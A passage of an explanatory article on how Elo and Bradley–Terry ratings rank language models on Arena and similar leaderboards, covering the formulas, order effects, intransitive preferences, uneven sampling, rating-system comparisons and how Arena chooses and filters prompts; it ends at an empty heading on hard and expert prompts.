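# Elo ratings for language models: prompts, win criteria, judges and rating stability

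## The Elo system and its move from chess to chatbots

An Elo rating is a number that represents a competitor's strength relative to others in the same pool. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one competitor will beat the other. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised the system for chess players, and AI researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The equivalent of a chess game is a battle, in which two models answer the same prompt, the text a user types in. A judge, either a person or another language model, compares the answers and votes for one of them or for a tie. A formula then turns many votes into one rating per model.

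Arena, a website where anyone can write prompts and vote, runs the largest public leaderboard of this kind. It opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. On 22 November 2026, its leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 points (Arena, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that Arena, which began as a research project, is now a company with $100 million in annualized revenue.

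### Why compare answers in pairs

Most tests of language models use a fixed list of questions, an answer key, and a program that counts the matches. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, works this way. Such tests cost little and anyone can repeat them. But *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the site's method, objects that fixed questions miss the open-ended way people use chatbots. The questions can also leak into the data that developers train on, which spoils later results. And nobody can write an answer key for many complex tasks, such as writing a condolence letter, even though most readers can tell a good letter from a clumsy one.

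Judges who score each answer separately, say out of ten, may give the same answer different scores because their standards differ. Chiang and colleagues thought it too hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one marking scheme, so they asked voters only which of two answers was better.

Later evidence suggests that even one person's standard changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on models whose versions never changed. Besides picking a winner or a tie, voters could choose "both are bad", which judges the answers on an absolute standard. For the same pair of models, the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters grew harsher over time, so a change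 in who was voting cannot fully explain the rise. The stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, the period with the most data, so voters had become stricter about what was acceptable without changing how they compared the two models.

However, a vote for the better of two answers does not show whether either was good, and two weak models can produce as clear a winner as two strong ones.

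### The two formulas

The Elo system consists of a prediction and a correction. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, write the prediction for a battle between models A and B as:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' current ratings. E is A's expected score, a number between 0 and 1. Without ties, it is the probability that A wins. When the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and E is one half. The 400 sets the scale, so a model that leads by 400 points has 10 to 1 odds of winning.

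After the vote comes the correction:

R′ = R + K(S − E)

R is A's rating before the battle and R′ is its rating afterwards. S is A's actual score, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K, the K-factor, is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. This original procedure, which updates both ratings after each game, is called online Elo.

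Suppose a model rated 1000 beats one rated 1100. The exponent is 100/400, or 0.25, and 10 to that power is about 1.78, so the lower-rated model's expected score E is 1/2.78, or about 0.36. It scored 1, which is 0.64 more than expected. With K = 32, which Boubdir and colleagues give as the usual chess value for novices, it gains about 20 points and its opponent loses as many, so the gap between them shrinks from 100 points to about 59. With K = 4, the value in the Chatbot Arena code that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces, the winner gains only about 2.6 points.

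If the favorite had won instead, it would have gained 11.5 points at K = 32, a little over half the reward for the upset. This imbalance makes the system correct itself. If the weaker model wins 36 battles in 100, it gains 20.5 points 36 times and loses 11.5 points 64 times, and the two sums cancel. If it won more often than that, its rating would climb until the predicted win rate matched the actual one.

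The ratings never fully settle, however, because every battle shifts them slightly. ChessBase's *Arpad Emre Elo* quotes Elo comparing rating a player to measuring the position of a cork on choppy water with a yardstick on a rope that sways in the wind.

### Reading a rating

The first formula converts any gap between two ratings into an expected win rate, the share of battles that the higher-rated model should win.

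| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

Small rating gaps mean little in practice. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the second-ranked model by 7 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%, and the tenth-ranked model by 26 points, which corresponds to just under 54%.

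Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, because the formula uses R_B − R_A and no rating on its own. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Chiang and colleagues therefore fix one model's score at zero and measure the others from there. The World Chess Federation's rating regulations describe its scale as "an arbitrary one" and set the class interval at 200 points (FIDE, 2023). A chess player's rating of 1527 can't be compared with a chatbot's rating of 1527, nor can ratings from two chatbot leaderboards be compared, unless someone has linked the two scales.

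A rating is also an estimate from a limited number of votes, so leaderboards publish it with a confidence interval, the range of scores compatible with the votes at a stated level, usually 95%. If two models split 1,000 decisive votes evenly, the 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 47% to 53%, which corresponds to a rating gap of up to 22 points in either direction. With 10,000 votes, the uncertainty falls to about 7 points either way. Because ten times as many votes make the estimate only roughly three times as precise, leaderboards need many votes to rank closely matched models.

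### From tournaments to assistants

The mathematics is older than Elo's system. In 1929 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo showed how to calculate players' strengths from the results of a tournament. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952, as Newman (2022) recounts in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, and it now bears their names. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a fixed strength, written π, and sets the probability that A beats B at π_A / (π_A + π_B). A competitor with three times the strength of another should win three games in four. Fitting the model usually means finding the strengths that make all the results together most likely.

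Elo ratings are the same strengths on a different scale. Replace each π by 10^(R/400), divide top and bottom by A's term, and the Bradley–Terry probability turns into Elo's expected score. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) accordingly treats the Bradley–Terry model as the basis of the Elo system. (Elo himself worked with the bell curve of the normal distribution; the logistic curve in today's formula gives nearly the same predictions and is easier to handle.)

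Elo's own contribution was practical. In the 1950s, American chess used Kenneth Harkness's system, which rated players on the quality of their opposition at individual tournaments. According to the World Chess Hall of Fame's *Arpad Elo*, Elo found it arbitrary and wanted something more mathematical. The US Chess Federation adopted his replacement in 1960 and the world federation in 1970, and Elo did the calculations himself until the mid-1980s. One person could do this because an update needs only the two players' ratings and the result. FIDE's *Anniversary of Arpad Elo* adds that the pocket calculator, invented in 1970, greatly eased the growing workload.

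AI researchers used pairwise comparison to train systems before they used it to rank them. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) showed people two short clips of a system's behavior and asked which was better. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices, used its scores as the reward in training, and likened those scores to Elo points in chess.

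Four years later the AI company Anthropic rated whole models in this way. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021), paid contractors chatted with two models at once and picked the more helpful and honest reply at each turn. The researchers randomized which model appeared as "A" and which as "B", and they showed all text at the speed of the slowest model so that contractors could not identify a model by its pace. They calculated a table of win rates from about 6,000 comparisons and fitted Elo scores to the whole table, instead of updating the scores after each comparison.

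The scores rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues attributed the plateau to the contractors, who had only brief instructions and a financial reason to hurry, rather than to the two largest models being equally good. This is an early example of a general problem with this method, since ratings can distinguish between two models only as well as the judge can.

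*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic, again used Elo scores, to compare successive versions of an assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the best version to professional writers about 57% of the time, equivalent to an Elo lead of roughly 50 points. The gaps between the basic models were smaller than those between similar models in 2021. Bai and colleagues attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but they suspected that it also mattered that the judges had grown used to better assistants.

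### The first Chatbot Arena table

Both Anthropic studies relied on paid workers and covered one company's models. In the spring of 2023, several new freely available chatbots appeared each month, and there was no good way to compare them. LMSYS, a research organization, opened a public website to compare them on 24 April and published its first ranking on 3 May in the post *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The post cites Anthropic's use of Elo ratings as a precedent.

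The table ranked nine models using 4,700 votes. Vicuna-13B, which LMSYS had built, came first with 1169 points, and StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B came last with 858. The Elo formula predicts that Vicuna would win 86% of battles between the two. LMSYS compared the predicted and observed win rates for all pairs and found that they agreed fairly well.

All nine models are still on Arena's text leaderboard, between rank 393 and rank 427. In three and a half years, only Alpaca and the OpenAssistant model have swapped places. This agreement is weaker evidence that the early ranking was accurate if the current one still includes the early votes. Even so, a few thousand votes were apparently enough to put models in a rough order when the gaps between them were wide. The top ten of November 2026 are much harder to order because they span only 26 points.

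A battle today runs much as it did then. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the user types a prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. A user who cannot decide yet may send the same two models a follow-up prompt. After the user votes, the site reveals the names and draws two new models for the next prompt. Users can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking. Otherwise users might vote for a famous model even if its answer was not better. An answer can still reveal which model wrote it by mentioning the model's maker, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that contained words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic".

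### What the founders wanted from a rating

LMSYS had specific reasons for choosing Elo. The launch post names three properties that a good system of pairwise comparison should have.

Scalability means that the system must work even when there are too many models to test every pair. Nine models make 36 pairs, so 4,700 votes average about 130 per pair. The 427 models of November 2026 make 90,951 pairs, many of which can't have been tested because the older model left the site before the newer one arrived. Ratings allow these models to be compared through shared opponents. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C in 76% of battles, even if those two were never paired.

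Incrementality is the ability to rate a new model after relatively few battles. For example, a new model that wins 64% of its battles against a model rated 1400 should be rated near 1500, and that rating can be used to predict its win rate against every other rated model.

The third property, a unique order, requires that for any two models the ratings must show which ranks higher or whether they tie. Giving each model a single number guarantees this, even if voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A clear ranking is therefore not evidence that voters' preferences are transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Boubdir and colleagues point out that Elo's design assumes transitivity. Its predictions for models that have never been compared directly also depend on this assumption.

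Chatbot Arena used online Elo only briefly. Chess federations update ratings game by game because players improve and decline and their games take place all over the world. In December 2023, LMSYS explained in *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* that it had switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all votes at once, because the site holds every vote in one place and most models stay the same. The scores are still called "Elo".

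### Four decisions

The Elo formulas do not specify how the prompts are chosen or who judges the answers. LMSYS's launch post compares Chatbot Arena with other evaluations of the time by the source of the questions, the evaluator and the type of score. To evaluate its Vicuna model, LMSYS had used OpenAI's GPT-4 both to write the questions and to judge the answers, and had reported plain win rates. Stanford's Alpaca was evaluated by human judges on a prepared set of instructions. Chatbot Arena took both prompts and votes from its users and converted the votes into Elo ratings. The same two models could rank in a different order depending on which method was used.

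Anyone who sets up such a contest therefore has to choose the prompts, the judge and the method of calculation. The last decision, which the post's comparison leaves out, is what counts as a win. Voters need a way to say that two answers are equally good or equally bad, and the calculation needs a rule for handling those votes. LMSYS was still working on this after the site opened, and added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, five days into the voting.

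## Calculating ratings from votes

Because chess players improve and decline, a chess rating has to give old results less weight than new ones. Online Elo does this because each update dilutes the earlier results. If two evenly matched players meet repeatedly with K = 32, each new game reduces the influence of all earlier games by about 9%. After 25 more games, a result has less than a tenth of its original weight.

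A language model doesn't change once its developer has fixed its version, so its first vote is as informative as its ten-thousandth. A method that gives less weight to earlier votes loses some of that information.

### The order of the battles

Online Elo also makes ratings depend on the order of the battles. Suppose models A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins one battle. A wins first, which puts A at 1016 and B at 984. B now has an expected score of 0.454, so its win earns 17.5 points. B finishes at 1001.5 and A at 998.5. If B had won first, A would have finished 3 points ahead, even though each model would still have one win.

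A three-point difference hardly matters, but more votes do not remove the effect, because the last few battles always count most. If two evenly matched models keep meeting at K = 32, the gap between their ratings fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 75 points. By comparison, a model that wins 51% of its battles against another should lead it by only 7 points. Lowering K to 4 reduces the fluctuation to about 26 points, but new models then take longer to reach the right rating. A model that belongs 200 points above its starting rating needs about 500 battles to gain the first 180 points at K = 4, compared with about 60 at K = 32.

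Boubdir and colleagues measured the order effect by simulating 1,000 results between two models, with the better one's chance of winning set at 51%, 55% or 60%. They calculated online Elo ratings from a starting value of 1400, then shuffled the same results and recalculated the ratings, for up to 10,000 different orders. Any difference between the ratings therefore came from the order alone.

At 60%, a single order was enough for stable ratings. Near 50%, the two ratings kept crossing, and averaging over 100 or more orders removed most of the instability. The researchers also tried K-factors of 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64. A high K made the ranking of close models less reliable with a single order, but helped the ratings separate faster with 100 orders.

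They repeated the exercise with human votes on answers to 400 prompts, leaving out ties. Flan-T5-XXL beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL in 64% of battles, and their ranking held under every setting. Dolly-v2-7B beat Dolly-v2-12B in only 51%, and their ranking was volatile with one order but steadier when averaged over 100 orders with a small K. However, with one vote on each of 400 prompts, a 51% result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 46% to 56%. Averaging over orders stabilizes the Dolly ranking, but the ranking could still be wrong.

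Boubdir and colleagues advise averaging ratings over at least 100 orderings of the votes, and using a small K for closely matched models and a larger K for models that clearly differ. The advice on K is hard to follow on a leaderboard because its operators do not know in advance which models are close.

They also warn that transitivity is not guaranteed, but their evidence for this is weaker. In one simulation of three models, A beat B with probability 75% and B beat C with probability 51%. With K = 1 and 100 orders, C finished 19 points above B. This misranking is an estimation error, since the probabilities are consistent with the order A, B, C. The simulation also included no battles between A and C, so it could not have produced a cycle.

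Such errors can come from chance, since a model with a true 51% chance of winning each battle loses the majority of 1,000 battles about a quarter of the time. Here the small K-factor was probably the cause. B lost points to A from the start, while C began at 1400 and came down slowly through its battles with B. Even if each model had won exactly its expected share of battles, C would have been about 14 points above B after 1,000 battles per pair. With K = 16, the ratings had time to settle, and B finished 8 points above C, close to the correct gap of 7.

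### Fitting all votes at once

The Bradley–Terry model has no K-factor and ignores the order of the battles. For any trial set of ratings, the Elo formula gives the probability p_ij that model i beats model j. Multiplying the probabilities of all the results that actually occurred gives the likelihood, which Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, write as:

L = ∏ (p_ij)^(y_ij) × (p_ji)^(y_ji), over all pairs i < j

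Here y_ij is the number of times that i beat j, and the fitted ratings are those that make L as large as possible.

If model A wins 60 of 100 battles against model B, the likelihood is p^60 × (1 − p)^40, where p is the probability that A wins a battle. This is largest at p = 0.6, which corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log10(60/40), or about 70 points. The results are 7.5 times as likely with a gap of 70 as with equal ratings, but only 1.4 times as likely as with a gap of 100. The votes therefore show fairly clearly that A is better, but leave a good deal of doubt about the size of the gap.

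With many models, a computer has to search for the ratings that maximize the likelihood. These ratings predict as many wins for each model as it actually won. If they predicted too few wins for a model, raising its rating would increase the likelihood.

Online Elo approximates this search one step at a time. The term S − E points in the direction that makes the latest result more likely, and K scales the step. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) identify the procedure as online gradient descent, a standard machine learning method that makes a small correction after each example. The ratings keep moving when K is fixed, but they would settle close to the Bradley–Terry solution if the steps became shorter as votes accumulated.

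Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call the online method's failure to converge both a benefit and a drawback. The method can track competitors whose strength changes, but it never settles on the true strength of a fixed competitor. The researchers use it in RedTeam Arena, which rates human players together with the models.

### Arena's switch to Bradley–Terry

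Arena began with online Elo and had the same problems. Chiang and colleagues found that the ratings varied considerably, and they looked for a K-factor that would keep them stable while letting new models rise quickly. They eventually averaged the ratings over 1,000 shuffled orders, much as Boubdir and colleagues later recommended. This stabilized the ratings, but the confidence intervals computed from the same shuffles were too wide.

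Arena switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, when the site had more than 130,000 votes. It did not need to update ratings after each battle because it had every vote in one place and the models mostly did not change. The two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same ranking. The main improvement was that the confidence intervals now reflected how many votes each model had.

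Arena still uses the Bradley–Terry model in 2026, and its FAQ describes the model as well proven for paired comparisons, quick to compute, and easy to extend with additional variables. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announces an open-source Python package that calculates all of the site's leaderboards, more than 30 times faster than the code it replaced. Anyone can run it on the votes the company has released. But the site's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), states that Arena releases only a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the method but can't reproduce the full leaderboard.

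The fit relies on four assumptions, none of which holds exactly: each model has a fixed strength, only the rating gap affects the outcome, battles are independent, and enough battles link the models.

### Fixed strength

A company can change the model behind its public interface without telling anyone. Until December 2023, Arena combined the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March and June of that year. When Chiang and colleagues separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which gives the March version an expected win rate of 57% against the June version. They were not sure why. Users might have preferred the March version, but the prompts or voters might also have changed after it was removed from the site, and it had never been compared with the newest models. They put it back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

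Arena now often gives dated versions of a model separate entries, and it sometimes discards old votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), on 12 July 2026 Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes cast on or after 1 July. In August it changed the scores of two image models to reflect the developer's own service instead of an outside host. Discarding old votes helps preserve the assumption that a model stays the same, but it leaves fewer votes, which makes the rating less precise.

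### Only the rating gap

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a battle depend only on the difference between the two ratings. Arena found two exceptions in 2026. Since March, it has turned 10% of ordinary chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and it began counting these votes in May. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left. A model also had an advantage if the earlier part of the conversation was written by a model from the same organization.

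Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the fit. Each term adds a fixed amount to the rating gap when its condition applies, and the fit estimates that amount together with the ratings. For example, if the left-hand position were worth 10 points, a model that trails by 20 would be treated as trailing by 10 when its answer appears on the left. Terms can also represent the style of an answer, and some researchers add terms for the reliability of individual voters. These terms can correct only for effects that someone has noticed and recorded.

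Even without bias, the win rates may not fit on a single scale. Suppose A beats B in 60% of battles, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in 60%. The rating model multiplies odds, so the first two win rates imply that A beats C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is 69%. If each pair has met equally often, the best fit puts A 47 points above B and B 47 points above C. It then predicts win rates of 57% for A against B and for B against C, and 63% for A against C. The order is right, but each predicted win rate is off by about 3 percentage points.

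*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) shows how to split such preferences into a linear part and a cyclic part, of which ratings can represent only the linear part. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 70 points. In this example, the linear part consists of the leads of 47, 47 and 94 points. The cyclic part adds about 23 points to A's lead over B and to B's lead over C, and subtracts about 23 from A's lead over C. A cyclic part of this size distorts the predictions without changing who beats whom, but a larger one can produce a real cycle.

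### Cycles

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 60% of battles. If all pairs meet equally often, every model wins half of its battles, so the fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair. Each prediction is off by 10 percentage points. More votes would make the ratings more precise but would not reduce this error.

The error is larger if A and C never meet. The fit then puts A 70 points above B and B 70 points above C, so it predicts that A would win 69% of battles against C, when A would actually win 40%.

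Cycles can arise even if every voter is consistent. In an example from *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), one voter ranks a above b above c, another ranks b above c above a, and a third ranks c above a above b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can represent such a group preference by giving each answer a single score.

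Nor does a cycle require voters to disagree. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example that amounts to three models whose answers vary in quality, scored here from 1 to 9. One produces answers of quality 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, another 1, 6 or 8, and the last 3, 5 or 7. A judge who always picks the better answer would prefer the 2-4-9 model to the 1-6-8 model in five battles of nine, the 1-6-8 model to the 3-5-7 model in five of nine, and the 3-5-7 model to the 2-4-9 model in five of nine. (Language models used as judges add another source, since they can produce cycles among nearly equal answers, as *ELSPR* (2025) explains.)

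If preferences may be cyclic or depend on the situation, a highly rated model may not be the best in every matchup. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues for votes that depend on context missing from the data, such as who is voting. The proof shows that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the alternatives by their average chance of winning when all pairs are equally likely to meet.

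This average depends on which other models are in the pool. If a copy of B is added to the 60% cycle above, A faces two opponents that it usually beats and one that it usually loses to, so its average win rate rises from 50% to 53%. C's falls to 47%, and B's stays at 50% because it draws even with its copy. The ranking becomes A, B, C, although none of the original models has changed. A company that releases several similar models could affect its competitors' ranks in the same way if voters' preferences contain such cycles.

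Daynauth and colleagues applied a standard test of consistency to 244,978 Arena battles among 57 models and found no statistically significant inconsistency. The test pooled votes on every kind of prompt, so it does not rule out such cycles within a single kind, such as coding prompts.

### Independent battles

The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the results, which is correct only if the votes are independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the standard fit as assuming independent votes from a single, unchanging distribution. But real users may vote many times or send the same prompt repeatedly. In an extreme case, if 100 people each cast ten identical votes, the 1,000 votes contain no more information than 100 would. A confidence interval calculated as if all 1,000 were independent would be about a third of its proper width. Repeat voting can also tilt the ratings toward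 the preferences of the people who vote most.

Arena filters its votes to limit such problems. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 it applied its other filters more consistently and started removing duplicate votes from its text-to-image and video leaderboards. It reported minimal changes in the rankings, which suggests that the removed votes had little effect on them. However, the data still include votes from ordinary users who vote often and have consistent tastes.

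### Links between models

Two models that have never battled each other can have comparable ratings only if a chain of battles connects them. If no battles linked two groups of models, adding 100 points to every rating in one group wouldn't change the likelihood. There is also no best finite rating for a model that has won all its battles, because a higher rating always makes its record more likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues add a penalty for extreme values to ensure a unique solution.

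Even a connected set of models may have too few links. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that the estimated strengths can become unstable when the network of comparisons is sparse or poorly connected. Errors add up along a chain of comparisons. If 100 votes link two evenly matched models, the 95% interval for the gap between their ratings is about ±68 points. If two models are connected only by a chain of three such links, the interval is about ±118 points.

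Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and it may sample new and leading models more often than others. This uneven sampling can change the ranking when the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately true. If it were exactly true, the results for every pair would fit the same ratings, so the choice of pairs would not affect the ratings in the long run.

Tang and colleagues constructed an example with five players, numbered from strongest to weakest. Each player does at least as well against every opponent as any weaker player does, so the correct order is clear. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but the two never meet. Player 3 plays only player 5 and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 loses 99% of its games against player 1 and wins 70% against player 4, who is almost even with player 5. The fitted ratings put player 2 only slightly above player 5 and player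 3 far above player 5, which leaves player 3 about 640 Elo points above player 2. In a simulation of 10,000 games, the confidence intervals of players 2 and 3 did not come close to overlapping, so a reader of that leaderboard would have had no hint that the order was wrong.

This error would not occur under uniform sampling, since the fit would then rank players by their average win rate, as Tang and colleagues prove. Arena tries to approximate uniform sampling by reweighting the battles, and it states on its policy page that the scores remain unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it uses. Although reweighting can correct an imbalance among pairs that have met, it cannot supply results for the many pairs with no battles.

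### Comparing the rating systems

How much these objections matter in practice depends on how far real votes depart from the Bradley–Terry model. Tang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including 1,493,621 Arena battles among 129 language models. They used half of each dataset to build extra variables, then checked whether these improved the fit on the other half. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the extra variables would help only by chance. They rejected the model for all eight datasets.

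The evidence was less clear for Arena than for chess or Go. The standard version of the test found no departure from the model, but a version with variables that can represent cycles found one, with a p-value of 0.001. With 1.5 million battles, even a slight departure can be statistically significant.

The same researchers compared how well five methods predicted the next result. Glicko, which Mark Glickman introduced for chess in 1995, tracks the uncertainty of each rating and makes larger corrections when it is high. TrueSkill, from Microsoft's Xbox Live, works similarly but uses the bell curve. Elo2k gives each competitor several numbers instead of one, so it can represent cycles. The pairwise method ignores ratings and uses each pair's past results. The table gives the average prediction error (log loss) for three of the eight sets. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score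 0.693.

| Method | Arena | Tennis | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.6607 | 0.6242 | 0.6898 |
| Glicko | 0.6602 | 0.6232 | 0.6893 |
| TrueSkill | 0.6611 | 0.6209 | 0.6894 |
| Elo2k | 0.6611 | 0.6365 | 0.6847 |
| Pairwise | 0.6619 | 0.6820 | 0.6853 |

The methods that allow cycles did worse in tennis, where about 50 matches per player were too few to estimate so many numbers. They did best in the card game Hearthstone, where the competitors were 27 types of deck with thousands of games each. Arena had even more data per competitor, about 23,000 battles per model, yet allowing cycles did not improve predictions. Any cycles among the Arena models were too small, on average, to help.

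Tang and colleagues also explain why Elo predicts well even when its assumptions are false. They compare its errors with those of the best fixed ratings chosen after seeing all the results. The average excess error shrinks at least as fast as the square root of N/T, where N is the number of competitors and T the number of battles. This bound holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false or the competitors change, but the step size must decrease over time, unlike the fixed K in the original formula.

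Daynauth and colleagues were more critical of Elo. They compared it with Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a method based on random walks, using the 244,978 Arena battles and an evenly balanced set of 2,858 battles among 11 models. They looked for groups of three models in which the first won most of its battles against the second and the second won most of its battles against the third, then checked whether each method's final ranking kept that order. On the Arena data, Bradley–Terry kept it in 77% of cases, Elo in 68% and Glicko in 57%.

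Elo did better on their other measure. They fitted each method to three-quarters of the battles, predicted how many each model would win in the remaining quarter, and scored the agreement between predicted and actual wins, with 1 as a perfect score. On the Arena data, Elo scored 0.90, Glicko 0.88 and Bradley–Terry 0.82. On the balanced data, all the methods scored 0.87 or 0.88. Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley–Terry's lower score to uneven matchups and report that the method overestimated GPT-4 Turbo, which had won 12,288 battles and lost 3,979.

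This result is puzzling because a Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each model's total number of wins in the data it is fitted to. The number of wins it predicts in a random quarter of the same battles should therefore be close to the actual number, especially for a model with so many battles. Another difference between the calculations, such as how they handled ties, may explain part of the gap.

Daynauth and colleagues nevertheless advise against using Elo to rank language models. Elo was the most sensitive to its settings, and some ranks remained unstable even after more than 1,000 reorderings. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven sets of battles and Bradley–Terry for small, balanced ones. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), however, found that Glicko-2 (a later version of Glicko) and an online form of Bradley–Terry had similar prediction accuracy, differing by at most 0.73 percentage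 points across five comparisons.

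## Choosing the prompts

Neither the Elo formula nor the Bradley–Terry fit accounts for a prompt's subject. A battle over a sonnet counts as much as one over a database query, so a rating averages a model's results over whatever prompts came up. A different mix of prompts can change how the same models rank, even if the judges' tastes stay the same.

Suppose model A wins 70% of coding battles against model B but only 40% of writing battles. If a share c of the prompts is about coding and the rest are about writing, A's overall win rate is 0.7c + 0.4(1 − c), or 0.4 + 0.3c, so A leads overall only when c is above 1/3. With 30% coding prompts, A wins 49% of battles and trails by 7 Elo points. With 40%, A wins 52% and leads by 14. Programmers and novelists can't see from either overall gap that A is 147 points ahead on coding and 70 points behind on writing.

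Arena's actual mix of prompts is close to that tipping point. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development. They think developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented among the site's users. A different group of users would submit different prompts. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied more than 580,000 prompts and 100,000 battles from Showdown, Scale AI's comparison platform. People in science and engineering mainly wanted problems solved, while lawyers often wanted documents drafted. Professions also differed in which models they preferred.

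### Users' prompts and fixed sets

The main argument for taking prompts from users is that they are realistic, since most come from someone who wants the answer. Developers also can't train on a prompt that nobody has written yet, though they can train on similar ones. A fixed set becomes less useful once it is published, because its questions can leak into training data.

But users also write prompts that do little to distinguish the models. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". The answers were often nearly the same, yet users picked a winner 79% of the time, which suggests that many of these votes were arbitrary. These prompts make up under 1% of the data, so they add only a little noise. A larger problem is that most of what users ask is easy for a good model. People who write a fixed set of prompts can decide how hard it should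 be.

Fixed sets are also repeatable. When Arena found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 outscored the June version, it could not rule out that the prompts had changed between the two periods. If every model answers the same prompts, a change in prompts cannot explain a difference in scores. Researchers can also remove some of the prompts and check whether the ranking holds.

*DashArena* (2026), a test of how well models build interactive data dashboards, checks how much its ranking depends on the choice of topics. It ranks eight models on 120 tasks, using 3,325 verdicts from an automated judge. Dropping any one topic moved no model by more than two places and reversed the order of at most two of the 28 pairs. Small samples of the tasks were not enough to order the closely matched models in the middle. A single ranking works well here partly because the tasks are so alike, so the result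 is weak evidence about a site where people ask for both tax advice and poems.

### How Arena filters its prompts

Arena keeps its users' prompts but does not count all of them in its ratings. In July 2025 it strengthened two filters. The first limits repeated prompts. Arena converts each prompt to a short code, called a hash, and counts how often each code occurs. It treats prompts in the top 0.5% by frequency as overused and keeps only a limited number of battles for each. This removes about 10% of all votes.

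A hash normally matches only identical texts, so a reworded copy would count as a new prompt. Jung and colleagues found that a popular trick question for chatbots, how many r's are in "strawberry", appeared 205 times with small changes in wording. They warn that such repetition can distort rankings. The effect of this question alone would be small, because 205 battles among 53 models come to about eight per model, out of roughly 5,100. A model that lost all eight instead of half would drop by about half a rating point. Rewording would matter more if many popular prompts were repeated this way.

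The second filter protects the models' anonymity. The site's early filter looked for company and model names. The newer one uses a language model to find prompts that try to extract a model's identity, such as "What is your name?", and removes those conversations and others associated with them. It catches less than 4% of votes.

Other filters deal with prompts that end up in the wrong category. In August 2025, an image model nicknamed "nano-banana" drew many new visitors to the site, and some asked for pictures in the arena for models that read images but were not set up to produce them. Arena removed these requests from that leaderboard in early September and from its text leaderboard six days later. In October it narrowed its coding category, which had been picking up prompts that only looked like code, and applied the new rule to old votes as well. The mix of prompts still changes, since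 Arena began counting battles inside ordinary chats in May 2026 and these tend to have longer and harder prompts.

### Hard and Expert prompts

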